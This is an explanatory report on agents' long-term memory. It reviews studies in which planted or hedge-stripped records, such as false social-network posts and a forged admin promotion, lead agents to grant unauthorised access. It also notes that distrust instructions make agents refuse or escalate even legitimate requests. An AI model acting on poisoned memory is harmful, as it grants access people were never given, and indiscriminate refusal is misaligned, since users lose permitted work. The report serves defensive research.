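# What AI agents should store in long-term memory, how long they should keep it and how it is corrected

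## How an agent's long-term memory works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model reads instructions, calls tools such as a search engine or an ordering system, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Long-term memory is the part of the program that carries information from one session to the next. It lets the agent save a customer's address, the outcome of an earlier attempt or its own assessment of a supplier, and use that information months later.

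A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge and are the same for every user. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) treats memory as the component that lets an agent adapt, because developers cannot update weights quickly. The context window is the text the model can process at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool results. It does not outlast the session. Claude Code, a coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window (Anthropic, *How Claude remembers your project*). Persistent memory is information that the agent stores outside the weights and can read in later sessions. Each stored item is a record.

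Persistent memory also differs from ordinary document search because the agent writes to it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 memory systems, makes this distinction. Retrieval-augmented generation, the standard way of giving a model access to documents, fetches passages from a fixed collection without changing it. An agent with persistent memory adds to its own store, and much of what it adds is in the model's own words.

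### The life of one record

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to buy supplies. In March the agent places three orders with Anna Brandt, a sole trader who imports packaging, and all three arrive late. The agent stores the record "Brandt is unreliable". It has no information about the port strike that caused the delays.

To create a memory record, the system gives a language model the conversation and tool logs, during or after a session, and asks it to extract whatever may be useful later. For example, if the logs from March contain order numbers, promised dates and arrival dates, a record that stays close to them might read "three orders from Brandt in March arrived late".

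During consolidation, the next step, a model rewrites this material into shorter records and reconciles them with the existing ones. *Memory-R2* (2026) includes a prompt for a memory manager that does this. For each new fact, the model may insert a record, update one, delete one or change nothing. Under the prompt, updates must preserve facts, but the model must also reduce any fact that does not fit into 20 words to its most essential part. With a limit like that, the model can easily turn three dated deliveries into a general judgment, and it often drops hedges and sources as well.

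The system must then decide whether to store the candidate in persistent memory. This decision is called admission, and the check that makes it is called the gate. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that can admit a candidate as a new record, use it to update an older one or reject it. According to the paper, such control is rare in current systems, and agents often accumulate large amounts of conversation, including invented or obsolete facts. A weak gate also lets in records that an attacker has planted.

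The final stored record is small. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes a record with the content itself, a type tag such as "fact" or "guideline", and further details about who owns the record, which task and session it came from, and whether a person or an automatic process created it. The details of origin are called the record's provenance. Other systems may return much less. Mem0, a company that sells memory for agents, gives a sample search result in its migration guide, *Platform*. The result contains the memory's text, a relevance score, a category and two time stamps, and its field for further details is empty.

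In September a manager asks the agent to compare a new quote from Brandt with two others. The system searches its memory, usually by similarity. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. It has already done this for every record, and it picks those whose lists point in nearly the same direction as the request's, commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Mem0's current service combines this comparison with matches on keywords and names, and by default returns up to ten records that score at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures only how well a record fits the request, not whether the record is true.

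Similarity search also misses relevant records. Zhou and colleagues tested a basic version on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The score fell from 37.1 to 7.4 out of 100 as the supporting passage lay further back in the conversation. The agent may therefore fail to retrieve the March delivery logs for the September question, even though they are still stored.

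The system inserts the retrieved records into the prompt, beside the manager's request and the three quotes, and the agent recommends one of the other suppliers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without providing any evidence that the action is right. Here, the verdict on Brandt decided the comparison, although the late deliveries behind it were evidence about a port rather than about the supplier.

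Finally, the agent may store a new record, "chose another supplier because Brandt is unreliable", which is derived entirely from the earlier one. By now, six months separate the mistake from its effect. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as the main reason memory failures are hard to diagnose. In its example, a system first stores a user's preference correctly, but a wrong update later overwrites it, and the bad answer appears long after that.

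### Forms of memory

Memory records vary in how closely they follow the original events, from verbatim logs to extracted facts to more general reflections. *MemMachine* (2026) keeps each turn of a conversation verbatim, with its time, participants and session, and treats this record as the ground truth for questions about what someone said or decided. Many systems instead store extracted facts as short statements, such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free". To form reflections, MemoryBank, one of the older designs in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, periodically summarises a time-stamped stream of experiences and writes the summaries back into the same stream, where later summaries can draw on them.

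A profile combines many conversations into one description of a person. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT builds one in the background from the chat history, without waiting for the user to ask. Users see a summary of the profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, as The Decoder reported, and can correct individual entries.

Coding agents often keep long-term memory in plain text files. In Claude Code, people write files of instructions and rules, and the model writes separate notes on build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has learned. Claude Code loads both into the context window at the start of every session, but it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file. It doesn't use similarity search at that stage, so the model sees a wrong line near the top of the index every time, whatever the task.

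More condensed forms of memory lose more information. Zhou and colleagues ran the LightMem system once with users' exact words and once with a model-written summary of each session. On LoCoMo, the exact words scored 38.9 for word overlap and the summaries scored 15.6. On LongMemEval, which tests recall across many sessions, the answer contained the correct phrase 26.0% of the time with exact words and 11.7% with summaries.

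That result concerns questions whose answers appear somewhere in the text. Logs are less useful for questions that nobody ever answered explicitly. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. The record "loves Thai food" helps an agent book this person a dinner table, but eight records of pad thai orders do not. This is the same inference as in the Brandt case, from repeated events to a lasting trait, and here it is probably right.

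### Stores that append and stores that overwrite

New information eventually contradicts an old record. An overwriting store then replaces or deletes the old record, while an append-only store keeps it and adds the new one.

Mem0 switched from overwriting memories to appending them in April 2026. Its earlier algorithm extracted candidate facts and reconciled them with existing records by adding, updating or deleting entries. The company found that overwrites sometimes erased key information and that deletions removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new algorithm keeps both cities with their dates. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also objects that overwriting leaves no history of the replaced value, so nobody can later establish what was corrected or when the old value applied.

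Repeated rewriting can also damage the content. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.4 that kept a memory of lessons as it worked through a stream of abstract puzzles. Its accuracy was about 43% when the model could rewrite old lessons and 50% when it could only append. Accuracy rose to 70% when the experimenters also hid the earlier lessons from the model while it wrote new ones. Most of the gain therefore came from hiding the earlier lessons.

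Appending makes retrieval harder because the system must find the version of a fact that is still true. Zhou and colleagues tested memory systems with questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. Mem0, which they tested as an overwriting system, and LightMem, which appends, each produced the correct phrase in 15.6% of answers. Zep, which keeps old facts but flags them as no longer valid, reached 44.4%. The systems also differ in other ways (Zep stores its facts as a graph of people, things and relations), so the flag may account for only part of the gap. Mem0 reports 93.6% for its new algorithm on LongMemEval questions of this type, but the company ran the test on its own platform and used a different scoring method. In its results on BEAM, a test with far longer histories, resolving contradictions scored 35.7 at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories (a token is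 roughly a word or part of one).

Several recent designs use supersession, which means they keep the history and mark what has changed. *Mem++* (2026) stores each document whole and attaches a date to statements that later ones have replaced. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) describes a store that shows the agent one current value for each settled question and keeps the values it replaced. Using these supersession links to prune what the model reads cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the system could use the retained values to recover from wrong updates.

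Suppose Brandt delivers an order on time in October. A store that overwrites might replace the verdict "Brandt is unreliable" and leave no explanation of why the company turned her down in September. A store that only appends would hold both that verdict and "Brandt delivered on time", and the next search might return either.

### Observation, report, conclusion and instruction

How far an agent should rely on a record depends more on how the record arose than on its form. An observation records what the agent directly received, such as a tool output or a user's exact words. A report records a claim from a person, page or document. A conclusion is a record the model produced by inferring, summarising or generalising. An instruction tells the agent how to act, on the authority of someone entitled to direct it.

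The wording of a record does not settle which of these it is. The sentence "Orders to Brandt need three weeks' notice" could be any of them:

| Kind | How the sentence arose | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The ordering system refused an earlier date and returned this message | A new query to the ordering system |
| Report | A colleague in the warehouse wrote it in an email | An answer from Brandt herself |
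| Conclusion | The model worked it out from the dates of a few past orders | More orders, or a reason why those few were unusual |
| Instruction | The head of purchasing told the agent to plan this way | A new decision by the head of purchasing |

The same message can be both an observation and a report. The colleague's email is an observation that the colleague wrote those words, but only a report of how much notice Brandt needs. If the agent stores only the sentence from the email, it loses this distinction.

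Some systems sort records along these lines. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) divides memory into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, its subjective beliefs, and summaries of people and things. It calls the summaries "observations", though they are conclusions under the definitions above. *QUMem* (2026) stores facts, preferences and insights separately and links each record to the episode it came from. For example, it classes "The user joined a swimming club" as a fact, "prefers swimming classes with a supportive environment" as a preference, and "tends to choose low-pressure exercise environments" as an insight for use in new situations. Someone could confirm that the user joined a club, whereas the tendency is the model's interpretation of the user.

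*DyadMem* (2026) restricts what the model may extract. Its rules forbid storing the assistant's speculation or treating the premise of a question as a fact. For example, a user who asks whether a shoe is broken has not stated that it is. The rules allow a judgement that the agent has formed through comparison or repeated verification, though three late deliveries in one month would probably not be enough to support one.

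Mem0's new algorithm, by contrast, stores facts generated by the agent "with equal weight". The company's example is an agent that confirms a flight booking, where the agent is a good source because it made the booking. But the rule also covers recommendations. If the purchasing agent remarks that Brandt is unreliable, the remark could be stored with the same weight as a statement from the manager.

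### What "permanent" means

Most of these records are easy to delete. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain files that anyone with access to the machine can edit, ChatGPT has a page for corrections, and Mem0 provides a delete function and an optional expiry date. A record can still be permanent in practice if the agent keeps using it and nothing prompts a review. Someone would have to know the record exists, look it up and have reason to doubt it. The manager who reads the September recommendation is unlikely to do that, and so is Brandt, who receives a polite refusal.

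OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. Its newer system revises some of them over time, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The system can make this revision because the record includes a date. "Brandt is unreliable" has no date and does not mention the port, so nothing prompts the system to review it when the strike ends.

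## How storage strips a conclusion of its doubt and its source

A remark usually comes with some indication of who made it and how sure that person was. Suppose a colleague in the warehouse tells the purchasing agent, "Brandt is probably closing her business." A memory system could store "Brandt is probably closing her business", which drops the source, or "A warehouse colleague said Brandt is closing her business", which drops the doubt. If it stores only "Brandt is closing her business", it loses both. Someone who reads the memory later sees no reason to check the claim if the doubt is missing, and can't go back and check it if the source is missing too.

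### From a remark to a clearance

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied this rewriting with an agent that controls access to a company's resources. Each user is a viewer, editor, admin or owner, in rising order of clearance. Alice, an invented employee, is only a viewer. Kwon gave a memory system a note announcing her promotion to admin, and in a later session the agent used the stored record to decide whether to grant her requests.

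In the paper's shorthand, consolidation turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". This happens through ordinary steps. In one test, Kwon prompted the model to extract short standalone statements that a later agent could rely on. Such statements omit the speaker, so "a user mentioned" disappears. The model also replaces relative dates with absolute ones. Mem0 turned a chatty message that "Alice made admin last Friday" into a memory that she "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which reads like a personnel record. When a record gives a current clearance instead of a past event, a reader has less reason to ask whether the promotion still holds.

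Kwon compared Mem0 and LangMem, a memory library from the company LangChain, with a control that stored every message verbatim. Mem0 and LangMem turned the note into a plain statement of Alice's clearance in 100% of trials, and the control did so in 0%. The control's result was almost guaranteed by the scoring rule, because Kwon counted a record as rewritten if it gave the clearance without a word such as "said" or "user:", and the control put the speaker's label in front of every message. The rates are still good evidence that consolidation removes the source. They are weak evidence that it removes doubt, because none of the five versions of the note contained a phrase such as "probably" or "rumour has it" to begin with.

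Other tests started from remarks that did express doubt. Kwon gave Zep, the graph-based system from the previous section, claims about twelve people. Zep stored "rumor has it" claims as facts for 11 of the 12 and dropped the attribution from attributed claims for all 12, but it never stored "probably an admin" as a fact. Kwon's later paper, *FACTWASH* (2026), tested an unmodified copy of Mem0 on ten doubtful second-hand remarks. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and an automatic checker flagged five of the other eight records. One remark began "Rumor has it" and gave no date, but Mem0 recorded that Alice was promoted "around late July or early August 2026". With only eight records, the true rate could plausibly be between 31% and 86%, and the checker also wrongly flagged one of five records made from confident statements.

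How often storage strips a claim of its doubt or source depends on the material. Kwon examined 20 bad records from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar limit on the claim. In a sample from real business email, only 2 of 29 bad records had lost one. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. In one case, an email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model stored "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Kwon was the only person who labelled the email records and, when relabelling 40 of them, gave only 28 the same label. The difference between the two kinds of material is large enough to hold despite that inconsistency, but the exact shares are not reliable.

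The source can also disappear before any user has seen it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. An OpenClaw agent wakes at intervals to read email, news feeds and social posts in the same session as its conversation with the user. The experimenters planted false posts on a replica of a social network for agents. In the worst conditions, routine saving moved the false content into long-term memory 91% of the time, and the content influenced behaviour in later sessions 76% of the time. The user never saw the post, and the agent later offered the claim as its own knowledge, whereas an agent that searches the web on request will probably show a reference the user can inspect. The tests used the January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose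 developers have since proposed a partial fix.

### Which wordings the agents obeyed

To test whether the missing source or the missing doubt causes the harm, Kwon bypassed the memory system and put differently worded records directly into the agent's prompt. Every version contained the false claim that Alice was an admin. The table shows the share of requests on which each model granted Alice access she should not have had.

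| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
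| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A user thinks she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests in the test. A model reaches it by granting everything an admin may access, so 81% means the model fully obeyed the record. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only to Haiku. Citing a forged "system of record" had no more effect than the bare claim, because the bare claim already had full effect. Expressions of doubt, by contrast, reduced wrong grants on every model.

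Some expressions of doubt worked much less well than others. "Alice is reportedly an admin" produced the full 81% on four models and 68% on Llama. In the explanations they wrote before deciding, GPT-4o mini and Llama dropped "reportedly" in all 19 of their grants and treated the promotion as settled. Sonnet remarked on the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway. Such explanations are an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model.

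To test whether these results came from a general bias towards granting access rather than from the record's wording, Kwon reversed the error, so that Alice was an admin but the record listed her as a viewer. Three models then refused every legitimate request when the record stated her role without hedging. When the record said "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama referred the decision to a person instead, while GPT-4o mini still refused.

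The second task was budget approval, and the record overstated the money remaining. The source again made no difference, as all five models wrongly approved 38% of expenses whether the figure stood alone, came from a user or came from a forged authority. Doubt had less effect than in the access task. GPT-4o mini and Qwen wrongly approved just as many expenses when the record gave the budget as "probably around" that figure, and they stopped only when it included a statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure.

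Retrieval does not filter out claims that have lost their hedges either. Kwon compared embeddings and found that "Alice might be an admin" was about as close to the confident claim as a confident paraphrase was. A similarity search will therefore return the hedged or the confident version for the same request.

### An old fact and no attacker

A record that was once true can do the same harm as a planted lie. Kwon wrote longer sessions in which someone mentions Alice's admin role early on, then the talk turns to other things. Her role later changes to viewer, and in half of the sessions someone mentions the change. When someone did, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests.

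In the other half, the change happened outside the memory system's input. Both products kept the old promotion as a plain fact, and the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 (69%) and 12 of 16 with LangMem (75%). A difference of one request doesn't show that either product is better. The contrast with the corrected sessions matters more, because it shows that the systems could handle a correction when they received one. In the Brandt case, the purchasing agent's memory system would likewise miss the end of the port strike unless someone mentioned it.

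### Tags, warnings and better wording

The simplest repair is to tag the record as unverified. After Mem0 had stored the false promotion, each of the five models wrongly granted 72% of requests, the maximum for that set. With the tag, the rate fell to between 28% and 52%. In a separate version of the access task, the tag had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. It also had a drawback when the record was correct, because Haiku then referred 74% of requests to a person although it had the right information.

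Kwon argues that a model can ignore a tag beside a confident sentence because the tag leaves the sentence itself intact. The tests do not fully isolate this effect. In the budget task, GPT-4o mini ignored a bracketed note that nobody had reconciled the figure, but another wording of the same caveat reduced its wrong approvals to zero. Small changes in phrasing clearly matter, so placement may be only one factor.

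As a stronger repair, Kwon told the agent that the record was unreliable and that it must escalate the request to a person if the decision depended on that record. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But the agent had only Alice's clearance to go on, so every decision depended on it. When Kwon repeated the test with correct records, all five models still escalated every request. The instruction in effect made the agent refuse to use memory rather than judge whether a record was true. That can be the right policy for a rare and dangerous action, although it removes the benefit of having the memory.

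Another approach is to keep the doubt in the record from the start. Storing messages verbatim only partly worked. Sonnet made no wrong grants when it read the original message, but the other four models still reached 72%. Kwon then changed the extraction prompt to make the model keep any hedge or attribution in the stored sentence. For doubtful hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements from good sources stayed confident, and the agent acted on them without errors or escalations. This is closer to judgement than the distrust instruction is, because the agent's behaviour changed only where the original evidence was weak. Keeping the hedges does not protect against someone who writes a confident lie.

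A hedge that survives the first rewriting must also survive later ones. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in brackets or in labelled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed them under tight limits, for example eight notes into 25 words. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Kwon published a prediction before repeating the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and found almost the same gap. Padding the bracketed notes with extra text did not help. Labels are an easy improvement, but on Haiku most of the labelled notes still lost their doubt.

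### A second source

The repair that worked best in Kwon's tests was to let the agent look Alice up in a staff directory, which correctly listed her as a viewer, and to tell it in the prompt to check the record there before deciding. Three models, Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama, then decided every request correctly and escalated none. The agent also followed the directory when the false record was a flat statement, so the instruction to distrust the record was not essential. Kwon concludes that no important decision should rest on a single memory.

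The directory was always right, so the test doesn't cover a second source that is out of date or copied from the first. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on retrieved texts that contradicted each other. The models preferred information backed by a government or a newspaper to information from individuals or social media. So models can take account of sources when they have two claims to choose between, which Kwon's agents in the wording experiment did not. But repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. Several stored copies of one false record might therefore outweigh a single good directory.

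The agent also has to check what it has stored. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Nakayashiki in which agents could check only a few of the memories they had inherited. They mostly checked memories that supported the plan they already had. When an unchecked memory contained a restriction that no longer applied, the agents followed it in roughly three of four episodes. Forcing them to check the decisive record removed most of the errors, but the experimenters had to know in advance which record that was. In Brandt's case, the agent would have to look up the cause of the March delays before rejecting her quote. An agent that already plans to choose someone else is more likely to check the other suppliers' prices instead.

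### Tests on newer models

Kwon's percentages describe small, invented scenarios. Several of the most striking ones, including 72% and 81%, result from the mix of requests, so they cannot predict how often a working system will fail. One person designed the tests and wrote all three papers. Three of the five main models date from 2024. Kwon also ran part of the wording experiment on GPT-5.4, whose rate of wrong grants was 0% after "probably" and similar words and 5% after hearsay. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still had a rate of 41% after hearsay. Stronger models may therefore be getting better at taking stated doubt into account, but they can do so only if the memory system has stored it.

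*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that stored claims can lose their source. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or makes a decision. In the other, the same content comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The researchers combined seven ways of writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some unadopted claims as if the user had endorsed them.

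The average rate was 17.8% of the unadopted claims, much lower than Kwon's 100%, mostly because the systems stored only 26% of these claims. About two thirds of the claims they stored lost the limits that came with their source. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate, 5.2%, largely because it stored so little. When the researchers made the models keep the claim, the loss rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

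Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents did with such records. Without any sign of the source, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A general warning that memory may be unreliable cut both kinds of action to about 26%, the same indiscriminate caution that Kwon found with the distrust instruction. Separate labels that classed each record by what its source could authorise cut forbidden actions to 5.8% without reducing permitted ones. Tags can therefore work better than Kwon suggests, at least when the label is correct and bears directly on the decision.

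Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* that open-weight models were similarly insensitive to sources. When they changed only whether a claim's source was trusted, the agent's action changed in 5.4% of cases with a competing claim and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. Both groups varied the source rather than the degree of doubt, so the evidence that agents follow confident wording still comes mainly from Kwon.

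### The comparison with human memory

People make a related mistake, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. They remember something but misjudge where the memory came from, for instance believing they saw something that they heard from someone or worked out themselves. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies source-monitoring theory to agents. Its system stores verbatim text separately from the model's claims and requires every claim to point to the text that supports it. The system averaged 48.3 on a version of BEAM with histories of 100,000 tokens, against 40.7 for the next best system. This result supports the design but does not show that agents and people make the error for the same reason, because BEAM tests recall.

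The sleeper effect is a narrower idea from research on persuasion. A person hears a message from a source they distrust and discounts it. Weeks later the message influences them more than it did at first, because they remember the content but no longer connect it with the reason for doubt. An agent appears to do the same thing when it acts on "Brandt is closing her business" months after a hesitant remark in the warehouse.

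In the sleeper effect, a person's link between a message and its source weakens over time. In an agent, a single rewriting step can remove that link within seconds, and the record then stays the same for months. The sleeper effect also assumes that people discount the message while they still remember where it came from. Most of Kwon's models gave a flatly stated claim full weight even with the source written beside it, so forgetting the source cannot be the whole explanation. A person usually cannot go back to the original experience, but a company can keep the warehouse colleague's exact words and let the agent read them again.

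## How an agent comes to treat its own conclusions as evidence

The record "Brandt is unreliable" is based on three late deliveries in March. By November the purchasing agent's memory may hold four notes against her: the original verdict, the September note about choosing another supplier, and two more from later comparisons. All four are based on the same three deliveries, so the later notes add no evidence about Brandt. If a search returns all four and the agent counts them as separate reasons, it is treating its own repeated judgment as confirmation.

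Two loops can entrench a mistake in this way. In the rereading loop, the agent reads its notes, repeats what they claim and stores the repetition, all without any new information from outside its memory. In the acting loop, the agent acts on a note and so never gathers the evidence that could contradict it. Once the company stops ordering from Brandt, she has no chance to deliver on time, and her record stays at three late deliveries out of three. The loops often run together, but they need different repairs. Tracing the four notes to their common origin would show that they repeat one claim, but it would not provide a new delivery by which to judge Brandt.

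### A memory that fills with its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, isolated the rereading loop. They invented companies and their figures, such as 68.91 million for "Baldrix Holdings", so a model could learn a figure only from the memory. They also wrote a false version of each figure that differed in one digit.

The store began with 10 records, and in the main experiment 9 of them were false. At each step the program drew 8 records at random, sent the model a plain question about the figure and added the answer to the store as a new record. After 150 steps the store held 160 records. The prompt never included the true figure or a warning that a record might be wrong.

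Five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each went through this with 44 invented topics, for a total of 220 runs. In 173 runs, the false records ended up in the majority, which I call a takeover. In 39 runs, the contamination rate, the share of records that are false, fell to 31% or less. Only 8 runs ended in between, compared with about 45 if the final rates had been evenly spread. The average final rate was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of it.

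Two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B, on different topics, illustrate the split. In both, the first draw contained seven false records and one true one. In one run, the model first answered with the true figure, gave it in 148 of its 150 answers, and finished with a contamination rate of 7%. In the other, it first answered with the false figure, never gave the true one, and finished at 99%.

Larger models did no better. The false figure took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, although the researchers had predicted this would happen in fewer than half. Neither model is current, so we can conclude only that the problem is not limited to small models.

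### The copy function

Chen and colleagues describe each model by its copy function γ(φ), the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the records it has just read are false. They measured it by counting answers during the runs.

| Model | 4 of 8 records false | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
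| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the store has n records and a contamination rate of f, meaning that a fraction f of the records are false. The chance that the next answer is false, γ_eff(f), is the average of the copy function over all the draws that such a store can produce. Each answer adds one record, so the contamination rate changes on average by about (γ_eff(f) − f)/n per step. It rises when γ_eff(f) is greater than f and falls when γ_eff(f) is smaller.

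The steep rise in the table explains much of the split. In a store that is 90% false, most draws contain seven or eight false records, and every model then usually answers falsely. Each false answer makes the next draw likely to contain more false records. If the first few answers happen to be true, draws with five or six false records become common. Gemma answers those correctly at least 90% of the time, so true records accumulate. In a control test, a scripted model gave the false answer 30% of the time regardless of what it read. It finished in the sparse middle range in 113 of 300 runs, which shows that the middle empties only when the answers depend on the records.

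This account is incomplete. For four of the five models, the formula predicts that a contamination rate starting at 90% will fall, yet the false figure took over in most of their runs. Chance variation in the early answers presumably explains the discrepancy. The direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs, and the paper does not explain why the outcome is settled so early.

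The copy function predicts how often takeovers happen if it is measured on enough topics. A simulation that used the function in place of Gemma produced takeovers in 61% of runs, compared with 68% for Gemma itself. With a function measured on only three topics, the simulation produced takeovers in 9%. It is harder to explain why the false figure still took over in 10 of 20 runs when Gemma started with just one false record in ten, since Gemma repeated a lone false record only about 3% of the time in the main experiment. The choice of topic accounted for 58% of the variation between the main runs and the choice of model for 6%, so the 3% average may hide a few topics on which Gemma copies readily.

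### Why the truth stays in the store

The store in these tests was append-only, so the one true record it started with was still there after 150 writes. At most 159 of the 160 records could be false, a maximum contamination rate of 99.4%. For an append-only store that starts with m true records and grows to n records, the maximum is (n − m)/n. The false figure took over in seven of the first 15 runs, and four of those seven ended within two records of the maximum.

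A true record does little good if the search rarely finds it. At the ceiling, where only one of 160 records is true, a random draw of 8 includes it one time in twenty. At 90% contamination, about 57% of draws include at least one true record. In a test with stores at that level, Gemma answered each question eight times, with a fresh draw each time. It was correct in 19% of single attempts, but it answered 63% of the questions correctly at least once.

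If a memory store keeps its old records, a falling test score can mean that the agent has become inconsistent even though the information is still recoverable. In a store that overwrites records, the information itself may be lost, because an update can remove the last true record.

### Real facts and ordinary search

Invented figures are an extreme case because the model has no knowledge to check the records against. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The false records named a different real capital. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best, compared with 100% on invented topics.

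Takeovers became much rarer too. In 360 runs of Granite and Ministral that started with nine in ten records false, the paper's breakdown implies takeovers in about 17%, compared with 70% and 82% for the two models on the invented topics. Results from a store of invented numbers therefore greatly overstate the danger for facts that a model already knows. A supplier's punctuality is closer to the invented case, because a model wouldn't have learned in training whether Anna Brandt delivers on time.

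The paper gives more weight to a rule that predicts whether the contamination rate will rise or fall. When the fraction of false records, f, is small, a draw of eight records contains one false record with probability about 8f and seldom contains more. The next answer is then false with probability about 8f times the rate at which the model copies a lone false record. This exceeds f, so that contamination rises, only if the copying rate is above 1/8. The rule predicted the right direction in 353 of 360 runs with real facts. However, those runs started with one false record in ten, and the error took over in only about 5% of them, so always predicting a decline would also have scored well.

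Most memory systems rank records by similarity instead of drawing them at random, and switching to ranking in a smaller test had a large effect. Takeovers fell from 53% of runs to 3% when one record in ten was false at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were. In a trial, the ranking returned the same eight records at 59 consecutive steps, so new answers had no influence on what the model read next, and whichever version led at the start kept its lead. The ranking could not favour the true figure because the question did not contain it.

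The percentages from the main experiment cannot serve as estimates for deployed agents. The model answered one question 150 times, the program stored every answer, and new information entered only when the researchers added it. A purchasing agent deals with many subjects, may merge duplicate notes and sometimes hears from someone better informed. The researchers say they did not measure how often real memory stores behave like theirs. They are keeping their code and registered predictions private until the paper is accepted, so outsiders cannot yet check them.

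### Four attempts to break the loop

The first intervention added verified records, which are true answers from outside the loop. Each addition raises the total from n to n + 1 records without changing the number of false ones, so it multiplies the contamination rate by n/(n + 1). It therefore has more effect on a small store than on a large one.

If a store starts with 10 records and 30 of the 150 writes are verified, placing the verified writes first multiplies the false share by 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 39/40 = 10/40 = 0.25. Placing them last multiplies it by 130/160, or about 0.81. Spacing them evenly lowers the natural logarithm of the false share by about (30/150) × ln(160/10) ≈ 0.55, which multiplies the share by about 0.57. All three factors are calculated from the paper's approximation, and the researchers did not run a test with 30 verified writes.

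The factors also do not predict the final contamination rate. All three schedules add the same 30 true records, so the final rate would be the same under each if the model's other 120 answers were also the same. Timing matters because an early drop changes which records the model reads next, which in turn affects what it writes.

The researchers tested 15 verified writes on three topics with all five models:

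| When the verified writes came | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| First | 20% |
| Evenly spaced | 33% |
| Last | 40% |
| No verified writes | 47% |

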